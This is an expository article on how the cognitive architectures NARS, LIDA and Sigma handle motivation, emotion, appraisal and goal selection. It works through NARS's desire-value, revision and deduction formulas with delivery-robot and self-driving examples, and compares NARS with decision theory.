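# Motivation, Emotion and Goal Control in the Cognitive Architectures NARS, LIDA and Sigma

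## What motivation, emotion and appraisal mean in a cognitive architecture

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design of memories and processes meant to support all of a mind's functions, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and action, in one system, whatever the task. To make the system do something new, a designer gives it new knowledge and leaves the architecture unchanged. Pei Wang's NARS starts from a logic, Stan Franklin's LIDA from a theory of consciousness, and Paul Rosenbloom's Sigma from a kind of probabilistic network, yet each designer gave his system something that functions as motivation and emotion.

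Emotion is not a standard feature of cognitive architectures. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, list the parts that researchers in the field broadly agree a humanlike mind must have. A working memory holds the current situation. One long-term memory stores facts and events, another stores rule-like knowledge of what to do, and further modules handle perception and movement. The system runs in short cycles, about 50 milliseconds each in humans, and learns a little from whatever it does. The list does not yet include emotion. A workshop in June 2022 produced a first sketch of where emotion might fit. Rosenbloom and colleagues refined the sketch and wrote to the participants twice for their views, but even that small group did not agree.

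### Many goals and little time

A program built for a single job has its priorities written into its code. A chess program, for example, never has to choose between continuing a game and recharging a battery. A general-purpose system has several goals at once and acquires new ones while it is working, so its designers cannot rank them all in advance. Comparing every possible order does not help either, because ten goals can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways and any new event may change the ranking.

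In 1967 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, asked how a processor that does one thing at a time, and has many needs, can survive among threats and opportunities it cannot predict (quoted in Gratch and Marsella, 2006, *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems*). He proposed two mechanisms. One ends the pursuit of a goal so that the processor can turn to another. The other interrupts whatever the processor is doing when an urgent need comes up, and Simon identified this interrupt with emotion. Gratch and Marsella note the irony that Simon and others then built models of single mental functions, in which the problem hardly arises.

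Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, hold that humans have many motivators that do not derive from one another, so no one can explain their behaviour by working down from one top goal. Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014), in *LIDA*, point out that memories, percepts and possible actions combine in far more ways than an agent has the resources to examine. Even so, they note, few architectures have a general attention mechanism.

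Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, go further and include the shortage in their definition of intelligence. They call a system intelligent if it can adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its processing power and storage are finite, problems can arise at any moment and may lose value with delay, and the input may concern anything. Such a system can consider only a few possibilities, the ones it judges important and relevant from experience. It therefore needs some measure of importance, and much of the discussion below of desires, feelings and appraisals concerns where that measure comes from.

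### The terms, with a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot is taking a parcel to a customer who expects it by three o'clock. The robot's battery is down to 15 per cent, and a pedestrian steps out of a doorway into its path.

A *drive* is a standing need, such as the robot's need to keep its battery charged. Charging the battery once does not end the need, which also isn't tied to a particular charger. A *goal* is a definite state of affairs to bring about, such as having the parcel at number 14 by three or the robot docked at the nearest charging point. Sun makes a similar distinction in *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, where drives are implicit and the agent generates explicit goals from them as situations change. Sun also separates low-level drives, which concern bodily needs, from high-level drives, which concern social needs, and adds secondary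 drives that derive from both. Keeping out of people's way might count as a social drive for the robot.

*Motivation* is whatever makes the system pursue some outcomes and avoid others, including the strengths of its drives and goals. The battery reading of fifteen per cent is a piece of data, and it motivates the system only if some process treats a low charge as something to correct.

*Appraisal* is the evaluation of an event by its relation to the system's goals and expectations. When the pedestrian appears, the robot's appraisal is that the pedestrian was unexpected, a collision would do harm, the delivery is now in doubt, and there is still room to brake. An *emotion* is the resulting state. It concerns a particular event and changes what the system does next, for instance by suspending route planning and giving all available processing to braking. A *mood* lasts longer and need not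 concern anything in particular. After a morning of near misses, the robot might slow down at every doorway, even when no one is there.

Lin, Spraragen and Zyda (2012), in *Computational Models of Emotion and Cognition*, define a *feeling* as the subjective experience of an emotion. A list of a robot's components can't settle whether it has any such experience. Franklin instead uses *feeling* for the states that supply LIDA's motivation. *Affect* is the general word for states, including feelings, emotions and moods, that register events as good or bad for the system.

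Lin and colleagues write that the field has no consensus on these definitions, and *Clarifying System 1 & 2 through the Common Model of Cognition* (2023) reports considerable disagreement over what feelings and emotions are. Modellers have proceeded without agreement by asking what an emotion does in a system and building something that does it. A machine can have an emotion in this functional sense, but that leaves open whether it experiences anything.

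### Where goals come from

Most AI research on goals concerns how to achieve them. Hawes (2011) observes in *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* that far fewer researchers have studied why a machine should have a given goal or how it should choose among several. He divides the subject into three problems, all of which the delivery robot faces.

*Encoding drives* means deciding how the system represents its needs. A designer could write the robot's need for charge as a threshold at 20 per cent, so that at 21 per cent it has no need to charge. A need that grows steadily as the battery empties can compete with a delivery long before charging becomes urgent.

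*Goal generation* turns a drive into specific goals, given the current state of the world. A low battery may lead to the goal "dock at the nearest charging point" on one street and "return to the depot" on another. Because the designer cannot list every goal in advance, the robot has to produce them itself.

*Goal selection* determines which of the resulting goals the robot acts on. Here, the robot brakes first. Whether it then delivers or charges depends on the distances and its remaining battery range. If the customer is two kilometres away and the charger is one kilometre beyond, the robot can deliver before charging if it has four kilometres of range left, but not if it has only two and a half. In a typical goal manager, generators propose goals whenever something changes, fast filters discard most of them, and a slower process decides which of the remaining goals to plan for.

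The division helps to locate faults. If a robot drives past a charger and runs out of power on the road, it may have no drive to recharge, its drive may never have produced a goal, or it may have chosen the goal of delivering its parcel instead. The robot behaves the same way in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

There is some evidence that the extra machinery helps. *A Framework for Goal Generation and Management* (Hanheide et al., 2010) compared two versions of a mobile robot that explores unknown space and identifies types of room, one with the paper's goal framework and one without. It concluded that an integrated system should have such a framework. One robot on one kind of task is weak support for a general rule, but the comparison does isolate the goal manager from the rest of the system.

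### What the designers took from psychology

Appraisal theory began as an attempt to predict which emotion a person will have in a given situation. Its central claim is that an event's emotional significance comes from its relation to someone's beliefs, desires and intentions, not from the event alone. For example, the same pedestrian may be a hazard to a delivery robot and a potential customer to the driver of an ice-cream van.

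Richard Lazarus, who began work on appraisal in the 1960s, distinguished two judgements. Primary appraisal concerns what the event means for the person, and secondary appraisal concerns the person's ability to deal with it. He called the response coping and divided it into two forms. Problem-focused coping changes the situation, as when the robot brakes and steers around the pedestrian. Emotion-focused coping changes the person's own attitude, for example by playing down a threat or giving up a cherished goal. Both change the relation between person and world, so a new appraisal follows and the cycle repeats. Emotion-focused coping matters for keeping a machine's goals stable, because a system equipped with it can get rid of a bad appraisal by changing its goals.

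Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published their account, usually known as OCC, in 1988. It sorts appraisals by what is being judged. People judge events as desirable or undesirable, actions as praiseworthy or blameworthy, and objects or persons as likeable or not. The account also distinguishes appraisals by who was responsible or whom the event affected. For instance, people feel pride when they judge their own action praiseworthy. Programmers have liked this scheme because it is easy to convert into if-then rules.

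Klaus Scherer's theory has more variables and puts them in order. A person first checks whether the event is expected, unpleasant or an obstacle to a goal, then who caused it, then whether they can do anything about it, and last how well it fits their moral standards and self-image. Each emotion corresponds to a pattern of results from these checks. The table gives five of the seven patterns that Lin and colleagues reproduce; "open" means that the theory allows any value.

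| Check | Step | Joy | Fear | Anger | Sadness | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectedness | 1 | open | low | open | open | open |
| Unpleasantness | 1 | low | high | open | open | open |
| Goal hindrance | 1 | very low | high | high | high | low |
| External causation | 2 | open | external | external | open | internal |
| Coping potential | 3 | medium | very low | high | low | open |
| Immorality | 4 | open | open | high | open | very high |
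| Self-consistency | 4 | open | open | low | open | very low |

Fear and anger both involve an outside cause and a blocked goal, but they differ in coping potential. The robot's encounter with the pedestrian is closer to the pattern for anger if the robot has good brakes, but it fits fear if the robot is on ice, where braking is useless.

These dimensions of judgement are called *appraisal variables*, and different theorists list different ones. Gratch and Marsella used seven in their computer program for appraisal: whose point of view applies, how desirable the event is, how likely it is, who deserves credit or blame, whether it lies in the past, present or future, whether the agent can control the outcome, and whether the outcome might change without the agent's intervention. Almost every list includes valence (good or bad for the system) or allows one to infer it, and most include some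 measure of intensity.

The main rival approach describes a person's affective state without such lists, as a single point in a space of two or three dimensions, typically pleasure, arousal and dominance. In the account of James Russell, a dimensional theorist, a person's state shifts sharply when a bear comes out of the forest. The person attributes the shift to the bear and only then appraises the bear in relation to any goal, so the appraisal explains a shift that has already happened. Marsella, Gratch and Petta wrote in *Computational Models of Emotion* that they knew of no program that follows this order. Modellers who use the dimensional space generally have appraisals move the point.

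Appraisal theory dominates the software largely because it describes emotion in terms of goals, beliefs and plans, which AI programs already had. That is a good engineering reason to use it, but it has little bearing on whether Russell is wrong about people. The theory also leaves engineers a lot to invent, so two architectures can both follow Scherer and still behave differently. Marsella and colleagues complain that psychologists rarely spell out how a person arrives at a judgement of blame, or how several simultaneous appraisals combine into one overall state.

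The designer of an architecture also has to decide which appraisals to build in and which to leave to reasoning. Rosenbloom and colleagues distinguish "hot", "cold" and "warm" aspects of emotion. Hot aspects are bodily, and cold aspects are ordinary reasoning about emotion, such as working out who is to blame. Warm aspects are built into the architecture as fixed sensors that monitor the system's own processing and detect, for example, surprise or familiarity.

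### The three systems

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is the oldest of the three. Wang, who teaches at Temple University in Philadelphia, has been developing it since the mid-1980s, according to Digital Futures, a Swedish research centre. His aim is a general-purpose thinking machine that gets all its particular skills from experience. NARS reasons in a formal language called Narsese, whose simplest statements have the form "robin → bird" (a robin is a kind of bird). Each belief has a truth-value, which consists of a frequency and a confidence. If w⁺ out of w pieces of evidence favour the statement, the frequency is f = w⁺/w and the confidence is c = w/(w + k), where k is usually 1. Three favourable cases out of four give (0.75, 0.8). Confidence from finite evidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always revise a belief, which is why the system is called "non-axiomatic". Goals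 have a similar pair, the desire-value. The project is small and active. The Temple AGI Team lists open-source versions and applied work with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Cisco, and the programme of Temple University's *NARS Workshop* (2025) included talks on self-control and on combining NARS with language models. The basics were still being revised in July 2026, when Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, proposed how NARS should represent things to avoid. *DriftScript* (2026) offers a new programming language for NARS on the grounds that Narsese puts off non-specialists.

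LIDA grew out of IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, which Franklin's group at Memphis built with $1.5 million from the Office of Naval Research to automate the assignment of US Navy sailors to new posts. IDA searched the Navy's databases and negotiated with sailors by email (University of Memphis, *IDA and LIDA*). LIDA (Learning IDA) adds several kinds of learning and has a much larger aim, to model how minds work. It is based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes run side by side and compete for a small shared workspace, and the winning content is broadcast to all the others. LIDA has no single governing logic. Instead, small programs called codelets form coalitions that compete in this way in repeated, short cognitive cycles. The group released a software framework in Java and used LIDA agents to replicate psychological experiments,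 including one on the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss a second target that closely follows a first. *A LIDA cognitive model tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016) counted about seventy-five papers on the model. Franklin died in 2023, and Kugele (2023) dedicated a Memphis dissertation to his memory that May. Since then, LIDA's influence seems to come mostly through other people's work. For example, *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) uses the pattern of competition and broadcast purely as an engineering device, to monitor the health of a language-model agent.

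Rosenbloom began Sigma, his second architecture, at the University of Southern California in the late 2000s. He had earlier created Soar, one of the best-known designs in the field, with John Laird and Allen Newell. Sigma was meant to do with one mathematical device, the factor graph, what other architectures do with many separate modules. A factor graph is a network that breaks a large function into a product of small ones, for example f(x, y, z) = f₁(x, y) · f₂(y, z). To find out about z, the system sums f₁ over x, passes the result along the network as a message about y, multiplies it by f₂ and sums over y, so it never has to build the full table for all three variables. Symbolic rules and probabilities both fit this format, so one procedure can serve memory, perception and decision. Sigma also computes a few appraisal variables automatically, including surprise and desirability. In 2024,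 Rosenbloom and colleagues cited Sigma as a precedent for adding emotion to the agreed model of the mind. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) includes Sigma and LIDA among ten historical architectures.

All three are research systems, and none matches the leading AI of 2026 in capability. That AI is built on large language models, which are neural networks that acquire most of their abilities by training on enormous amounts of text, and on surrounding software that supplies memory, tools and a schedule of work. Wang presents NARS as a fundamentally different vision of general intelligence from the one these models imply. But when Fan and Lan compared the ten older architectures with forty-two recent mechanisms for language-model agents, they found that the newer systems already have much of the adaptive memory, failure recovery and resource scheduling that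 the older designers worked on, often because engineers arrived at the same solution independently. They also list five combinations of mechanisms that the newer systems still lack. One closely resembles LIDA, in that contents compete for a limited space, and the system broadcasts the winner and learns from the outcome what to let in next time.

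## Goals with degrees of desire in NARS

NARS treats a desire as a kind of belief. If the delivery robot ran on NARS, its goal of delivering the parcel would amount to a belief, held to some degree, that delivery leads to the system's overall desired state. Wang can therefore use the same formulas for beliefs and goals.

### Evidence for a belief

In a belief's truth-value (f, c), the frequency f is the favourable share of the evidence, and the confidence c grows with the total amount of evidence, w. For "robin → bird", Wang and colleagues count as favourable any known kind of robin that is also a kind of bird, and any wider category, such as animal, that includes both. A kind of robin that turned out not to be a bird would count against the statement. These counts define what a truth-value means, but NARS rarely does the counting itself. It receives truth-values from users or computes them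 from other beliefs. If a user gives no truth-value, NARS uses (1.0, 0.9). Since w = kc/(1 − c), this default corresponds to 9 units of evidence when k = 1, all favourable.

To choose between competing answers, NARS combines frequency (f) and confidence (c) into one number, the *expectation*. Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, derives it from the range in which the frequency could lie after k more units of evidence. If k is 1, three favourable cases out of four could become three or four out of five, a range from 0.6 to 0.8. The expectation is the midpoint, 0.7, and the general formula is e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5. The less evidence there is for a given frequency, the closer the expectation is to 0.5. A route that worked on its only trial has a frequency of 1 but an expectation of 0.75, while a route that worked 90 times out of 100 has an expectation of about 0.90, so NARS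 prefers the second.

Statements can also describe and link events, as in "A ⇒ C" (if A, then C). An *operation* is an event, such as braking, that the system can bring about by running code. Most of NARS's knowledge about its own actions has the form "(condition, operation) ⇒ consequence".

### From a desire to an action

Course notes from Temple University, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, define a goal as an event that the system desires to realize. According to the notes, AI researchers usually describe goals as certain, static and complete, but a system short of knowledge has goals that conflict and change. NARS therefore gives desire a degree. The *desire-value* of an event S is the truth-value of the statement "S ⇒ D", where D is the desired state in which all the system's goals are satisfied. Wang and Hammer (2015), in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, explain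 this value with an idealised count. If S has w consequences and w⁺ of them are good for the system's goals, the desire-value is (w⁺/w, w/(w + 1)).

The system's memory contains no description of D. D is used to define desire-values, and the calculations never need its content. If the robot believes "ringing the bell ⇒ parcel delivered", it can combine this belief with its desire-value for delivery, which is the truth-value of "parcel delivered ⇒ D". Ordinary deduction then gives a truth-value for "ringing the bell ⇒ D", which is the desire-value of ringing the bell.

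*Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) describes how NARS processes a goal, whether a user supplied it or the system derived it. NARS first merges the new desire with any it already has for the same event, then computes the expectation of the result and compares it with a fixed desire threshold. If the expectation is higher, NARS checks its beliefs to see whether the event is already happening. If it is, NARS does nothing more. If the event is not happening and is an operation, NARS executes it. If it is not an operation, NARS looks for beliefs about what would lead to it and derives new goals from them. These goals go through the same steps and compete separately for the system's time.

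The merging step uses the *revision rule*, which adds up evidence. Suppose the robot has a desire of (1.0, 0.9) to enter a courtyard, and then another goal supplies an opposing desire of (0.0, 0.5). With k = 1 the first carries 9 units of evidence, all in favour, and the second carries 1 unit, against. Pooled, they give 9 favourable units out of 10:

f = 9/10 = 0.90

c = 10/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.91

e ≈ 0.91 × (0.90 − 0.5) + 0.5 ≈ 0.86

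If the threshold were 0.6, the robot would still go in. With six units of opposing evidence instead of one, the expectation would fall to about 0.59 and the robot would stay out. With nine, it would fall to exactly 0.5, the same value as for an event with no evidence. The robot does nothing in either case, though confidence is about 0.95 with nine opposing units and zero with no evidence.

Revision is valid only when the two desires rest on separate evidence, since otherwise the system would count the same evidence twice. NARS attaches to each sentence a list of the inputs it rests on and does not merge two sentences whose lists overlap. Because the lists have a maximum length, Wang accepts that the system may miss an overlap between conclusions that rest on many inputs.

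A derived desire is weaker than the one it came from. The deduction formula multiplies the two frequencies, and it multiplies all four numbers to get the new confidence:

f = f₁f₂

c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

If the robot starts from a goal of (1.0, 0.9) and works backwards through beliefs of (0.9, 0.9), the expectation is 0.95 for the original goal and 0.79, 0.66 and 0.58 for the successive derived goals. With the threshold at 0.6, the robot would not act on the third derived goal. But if a separate chain of reasoning supported the same event equally strongly, the merged expectation would be about 0.62, enough to act on. This caution is deliberate, because a step that helps one goal may damage a more important one. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains that NARS therefore lets a newly derived goal adjust the desire-value of its event before the system commits to anything.

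Wang's 2010 rule also required a goal to be plausible, meaning that the system had evidence of some way to achieve it. It compared p(d − 0.5) + 0.5 with the threshold, where d is the expected desirability and p the expected plausibility. An event with d = 0.95 but p = 0.2 would score 0.59 and fail a threshold of 0.6. Under the 2021 rule, which uses only desirability, the same event would pass, and the system would start looking for a way to achieve it. The formula for derived desires is also less settled than the example suggests. Xu reports that the main book on the logic does not specify it and that some earlier work used c₁c₂ for the confidence, which lets the system derive desires further along a chain.

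### Driving with a pedestrian in the road

Hahm and colleagues give a NARS-controlled car two goals, to drive forward and not to hit pedestrians, along with two operations, drive and brake, and some simple background knowledge. The goals are compatible until a pedestrian stands in the middle of the road. When the car then processes the second goal, it can derive desires to brake and not to drive, each with the value (1.0, 0.9), for example.

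If the user's goal to drive has the default value, it contributes 9 units in favour of driving. The desire not to drive contributes 9 units against it, because negation turns (1.0, 0.9) into (0.0, 0.9). The merged expectation for driving is 0.5, which is too low to act on, while the expectation for braking is 0.95. The car therefore brakes and stops driving, even though no rule ranks safety above progress.

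The result depends on the numbers, though. If the user had entered the goal to drive with a confidence of 0.99, that goal would carry 99 units of evidence, and its expectation after merging would be about 0.91. Driving and braking would then both pass any threshold up to about 0.91. The system treats "Do not hit pedestrians" as one more source of evidence, which enough opposing evidence can outweigh.

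The wording of the second goal also causes a problem. NARS programmers have commonly expressed "avoid G" as the goal "not G". Bowen Xu (not the Boyang Xu of the 2021 paper) showed in 2026 that this can make a system do what it should avoid. In his example, pressing a button while a light is on leads to hurt with frequency 0.7, but pressing in general is followed by no hurt with frequency 0.9. Given the goal "not hurt", the system finds that pressing usually leads to "not hurt" and derives a goal to press. Since 0.9 is more than 0.7, it may press even when the light is on. A system controlling a car could make the same mistake, because nearly every moment of driving is followed by no collision, so the goal "no collision" would become a reason to drive.

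Xu's remedy is a separate kind of sentence, the *anti-goal*, whose aversion-value measures how far an event leads to the opposite of the desired state. If an action leads to an event the system avoids, it avoids the action too. The absence of hurt after an action no longer supports doing it. The system acts to prevent hurt only if hurt follows when it does not act and stops following when it does.

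Xu tested the idea in a small program with one button and four situations. In two of them the program had to press the button, either to get food or to avoid hurt, and in the other two it had to hold still for the same ends. It pressed at random for 80 cycles to gain experience, then followed its own goals for another 80 and chose correctly in all four situations. The test shows that the new rules work as intended, but each run had only a single goal or anti-goal, so it did not cover conflicts like the one facing the car.

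### Desirability and priority

A desire-value has no effect until the system processes the goal, and a separate number, *priority*, determines how often the system does so. NARS groups its beliefs and tasks into concepts, one for each term, such as "pedestrian". In each working cycle it picks a concept, then a task and a belief within it, derives what it can from the pair and adjusts their priorities. It picks at random, weighted by priority, so an item with priority 0.8 comes up about four times as often as one with priority 0.2.

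*The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) explains why the system chooses items by lottery instead of always taking the most urgent first. Tasks in NARS have no natural end, since another belief might always bear on them, so the items at the top of a strict queue could keep the rest waiting for ever. A lottery gives a neglected item an occasional chance to prove useful and gain priority. Priority also fades with time, at a rate set by a second number, durability. With durability 0.8, a priority of 0.9 falls to 0.72 after one fixed period and to about 0.58 after two. A third number, quality, sets the minimum to which priority can fall. When a store is full, the system deletes the item with the lowest priority. Another version, OpenNARS for Applications, selects concepts without a lottery, taking a fixed number of those with the highest priority in each cycle.

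Priority and desirability can vary independently. At nine in the morning the robot may strongly desire to have the parcel at number 14 by three o'clock, but have no reason to spend time on it yet. By half past two the desire-value may be the same and the priority much higher. The observation "there is a pedestrian in the road" can have a very high priority without being a goal.

In the car, a strong desire not to hit anyone does not help if NARS selects that goal too late. Suppose NARS has a 5 per cent chance of selecting it in each cycle. The chance that NARS has still not selected it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, after 20 cycles, and 0.6 per cent after 100. Wang, Hammer and colleagues say an inference step takes on the order of a millisecond, so 100 cycles take roughly a tenth of a second. That may be fast enough for one selection, but a decision to brake can require several selections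 in the right order, and NARS does not guarantee that it will complete them by a deadline.

### Utilities, rewards and intentions

NARS considers one candidate action at a time and decides whether to pursue it, so it may pursue several or none. Decision theory and reinforcement learning instead compare the available actions with one another. In decision theory, a *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome. A rational agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each action and takes the action with the highest total. In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives a numerical reward from the environment or a designer as it moves from state to state, and it learns to choose actions that bring the highest total reward over time.

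The difference matters when every option is bad. A standard reinforcement learner choosing among actions with expected returns of −1, −2 and −5 takes the first. NARS does nothing unless some action has enough positive support. Xu points out that a reinforcement learner can also do nothing if its designer lists that among the actions, but for NARS it is the default. This reluctance to act is good in a robot that doesn't understand its surroundings, but it may be the worst trait for a robot on an icy hill with no good options left.

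*Belief-desire-intention systems*, a classical design for software agents, are closer to NARS. They keep separate records of what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. A NARS desire below the threshold resembles a wish, and one above it resembles an intention. Hahm and colleagues object that such systems tend to treat goals as having fixed meanings and a settled order of importance. In NARS, one more derivation can turn a wish into an intention, and new evidence against it can reverse the change.

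### The case against decision theory, and a reply

Wang and Hammer argue that decision theory and reinforcement learning rest on four assumptions that a general-purpose system cannot meet. The first is that the system has a list of all the actions open to it. If a lorry blocks the street, a delivery robot has to think of leaving the parcel with a neighbour before it can evaluate the idea, and it could compose endless other actions in this way. The second is that the system's beliefs form a probability distribution over complete future states, although real actions have unforeseen effects and a large stock of beliefs usually contains contradictions. The third is that a single value function covers every state. A system with several changing goals, some of which have no common measure, has to work out how desirable a situation is as part of the problem. The fourth is that the system has enough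 computing power to finish the calculation before it needs the answer.

Wang and Hammer also reject the classical theory as an ideal that real systems should approximate, though many researchers who accept the points above would still treat it as one. In their view, deciding well with sufficient resources and deciding well without them are different problems, and a solution to the first is not a standard for the second.

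A decision theorist could object that a desire-value records what share of an event's consequences are good and how much evidence there is, but does not separately record how good or bad they are. Suppose a robot that drives round a blind corner at full speed always delivers its parcel on time but hits someone once in a hundred trips. The goal of punctuality and the anti-goal of collision both have the value (1.0, 0.9), and the beliefs linking speed to each outcome have a confidence of 0.99. By the deduction formula, punctuality contributes about 8 units of evidence in favour of speed. The collision contributes about 0.009 units in total, and making the anti-goal more confident can never raise that much above 0.01. An expected-utility calculation that valued punctuality at 1 and a collision at −10,000 would give speed a value of 1 − 100 = −99, so the robot would slow down.

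The designers of a NARS robot could add a goal to slow down at blind corners, which speeding would violate every time. This works for dangers that someone has foreseen. The blind-corner example also casts doubt on Wang and Hammer's passing claim that NARS reproduces the classical choice as a special case when all the actions are known and only one is possible. They give no proof, and NARS and the classical method disagree in this example unless someone first converts the size of the harm into an amount of evidence.

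The decision theorist can also point out that NARS is more classical than it looks. In terms of evidence, its expectation is (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k), the same estimate a Bayesian statistician would get by starting with k/2 imaginary positive cases and k/2 imaginary negative ones. NARS in principle uses no prior probabilities, but it acts on a number that behaves as if it included one. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares NARS with PLN, a logic built on probability theory, and finds that the two often give similar results when the underlying probabilities are highly uncertain. The paper also warns that "expectation" in NARS is not the expected value of probability theory. The similar formula therefore does not make NARS a maximiser of expected utility.

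The design also has something like a utility function. Wang, Hammer and colleagues describe the overall objective of OpenNARS as raising a weighted sum of how far its tasks are achieved, with more weight on tasks of higher priority. NARS never calculates this sum, and the weights shift from cycle to cycle. A decision theorist would reply that utilities can be a useful standard even if no one calculates them. An agent with circular preferences can lose money on a series of trades that each look good to it, and classical decision theory explains what has gone wrong. Wang would have to answer that no system with limited time can check all its preferences for such circles. That is true and explains why the mistakes happen, but they are still mistakes.

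The objections about lists of actions and computing power are stronger against the textbook versions of the theory than against its use in practice. Reinforcement learning now trains language models that compose their actions, including whole computer programs, a piece at a time from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody has to list the programs in advance. On computing power, NARS addresses the right problem, but its solution is still weak. The course notes *Memory and Control* acknowledge that its control mechanism is less mature than its logic. *Non-Axiomatic Term Logic* (2022), an outside proposal that builds on Wang's logic, calls the reasoning algorithm very naive and says it has difficulty weeding out useless inferences in the time available. The proposal suggests using reinforcement learning to train the choice of inference steps.

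## Derived goals that become independent in NARS

A derived goal in NARS begins as a step towards another goal, but the system then handles it like any other goal. Suppose the delivery robot derives the goal of entering a courtyard from the goal of delivering a parcel. Other goals can add to the support for entering the courtyard, and that goal can persist after the customer has cancelled the order.

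### Working backwards from a goal

Forward inference goes from beliefs to further beliefs. If the robot believes that the parcel is with a neighbour, and that parcels left with neighbours reach the customer, it can conclude that this parcel will reach the customer. Backward inference uses the same rule in reverse. The robot starts with the goal of getting the parcel to the customer, combines it with the belief about neighbours, and derives the goal of getting the parcel to a neighbour.

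Hahm and colleagues give the general condition. From a goal G and a belief B, NARS derives a new goal G′ exactly when a forward rule could get from the achievement of G′, together with B, to the achievement of G:

{G, B} yields the goal G′ if and only if {G′ achieved, B} yields "G achieved"

G′ can meet the condition without being the best or only way to reach G. B can also be false, so G′ may turn out to be useless for G or even hinder it. Wang and Hammer add that the system usually derives a goal as a means to one end in isolation, so the derived goal can conflict with another goal, as in the case of the car and the pedestrian.

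Some goals have no parent goal. Wang and colleagues describe an operation by which a judgement directly triggers a goal, so that "It is cold" leads to "Close the window!"

Programs that break goals into subgoals usually do so by deduction alone. NARS also works backwards from beliefs that it reached in less reliable ways:

- *Induction* generalises from cases. One parcel left with a neighbour reached its owner, so perhaps parcels left with neighbours generally do.
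- *Abduction* reasons from a shared feature. Open gates show a green light and this gate shows a green light, so perhaps it is open.
- *Analogy* carries a belief over to something similar. The side door works at number 12, and number 14 is the same kind of house, so perhaps its side door works too.

Each of these beliefs gives the robot something to try, but each could be wrong. The neighbour may be dishonest, the green light may only mean that the gate has power, and the side door at number 14 may be bricked up. A goal derived from such a belief is therefore an educated guess. In NARS with k = 1, a single step of induction or abduction gives a belief a confidence of at most 1/2, however certain the premises are, and a goal derived from that belief has an expectation below 0.75. Deduction can give a belief a confidence close to 1.

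### Selling a car to get rich

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenNARS. The system receives two observations, that Michael sells a car and that Michael gets rich. From these it forms the belief that someone who sells a car gets rich, with the truth-value (1.0, 0.31). The user then enters the goal "I want to be rich!", which has the default value (1.0, 0.9). The system puts itself in Michael's place and derives the goal of selling a car. The deduction formula gives its desire-value and expectation:

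f = 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0

c = 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.31 ≈ 0.28

e ≈ 0.28 × (1.0 − 0.5) + 0.5 = 0.64

The frequency is 1.0 because the system has seen no counterexample, and the confidence is low because it has seen only one case. Michael may have inherited his money the week after the sale. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that treating the order of events as evidence of a cause often leads to mistakes, and they rely on later counterexamples to correct those mistakes.

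Whether the system tries to sell a car depends on its desire threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a desire with only favourable evidence needs a confidence above 0.6, which corresponds to 1.5 units of evidence. One derivation supplies 0.28/0.72 ≈ 0.39 units, so the system needs about four derivations.

| Independent derivations | Units of evidence | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.640 |
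| 2 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.54 | 0.769 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.61 | 0.804 |

The derivations must be independent, because NARS does not merge desires that rest on overlapping evidence. Repeating the inference about Michael therefore adds nothing. Four different beliefs about how car sales lead to wealth would not be enough either, since all four derivations would rest on the same input goal of being rich. The system would need something like four separately entered goals, such as getting rich, clearing the driveway, saving on insurance and taking more exercise, each linked to selling a car by a different person's experience.

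More cases like Michael's also help, because they strengthen the belief before the system uses it. If each case carries as much evidence as his, four cases give the belief a confidence of 0.64 and the derived goal an expectation of 0.79, while five cases raise these to 0.69 and 0.81. A system that wanted only money would therefore have to see five people get rich after selling cars.

The threshold of 0.8 is only an illustration. Hahm and colleagues call it a "personality parameter" that represents the system's cautiousness. A version of NARS published on the website of SWI-Prolog, a Prolog implementation, sets it at 0.51. At that threshold, a confidence of just over 0.02 is enough, so the system would want to sell a car after hearing about Michael alone.

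### Subgoal trees and independent goals

Many AI programs arrange their goals in a tree, with the original goal at the top and the means to each goal below it. A branch ends in an action the program can carry out, a condition that already holds, or a goal for which the program knows no means. Each subgoal exists only to serve the goal above it, so if a customer cancels an order, the program can delete the delivery goal and everything below it, including entering the courtyard and ringing the bell. *The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's online book, compares such a subgoal to an ordinary program's subroutine, which runs only as part of the routine that called it.

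NARS puts a derived goal in the same buffer as its other new tasks, where it competes for processing time. The system keeps a limited record of the goal's origins, but the goal does not need its parent to persist. It may receive more processing time than its parent and last longer.

A new guess usually starts well behind its parent, however. In *‘OpenNARS for Applications’*, an input has priority 1, and the system calculates the priority of a derived goal by multiplying four numbers: the parent's priority, the expectation of the belief that links the two goals, the expectation of the new goal, and a factor that falls as the statement gets more complex. If the statement about selling the car has seven parts, the last factor is 1/log₂(8), or one third. The new goal then starts at

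1 × 0.655 × 0.64 × 1/3 ≈ 0.14

If the system keeps deriving the same goal and finds no evidence against it, Hahm and colleagues expect the goal's confidence and priority to become extremely high.

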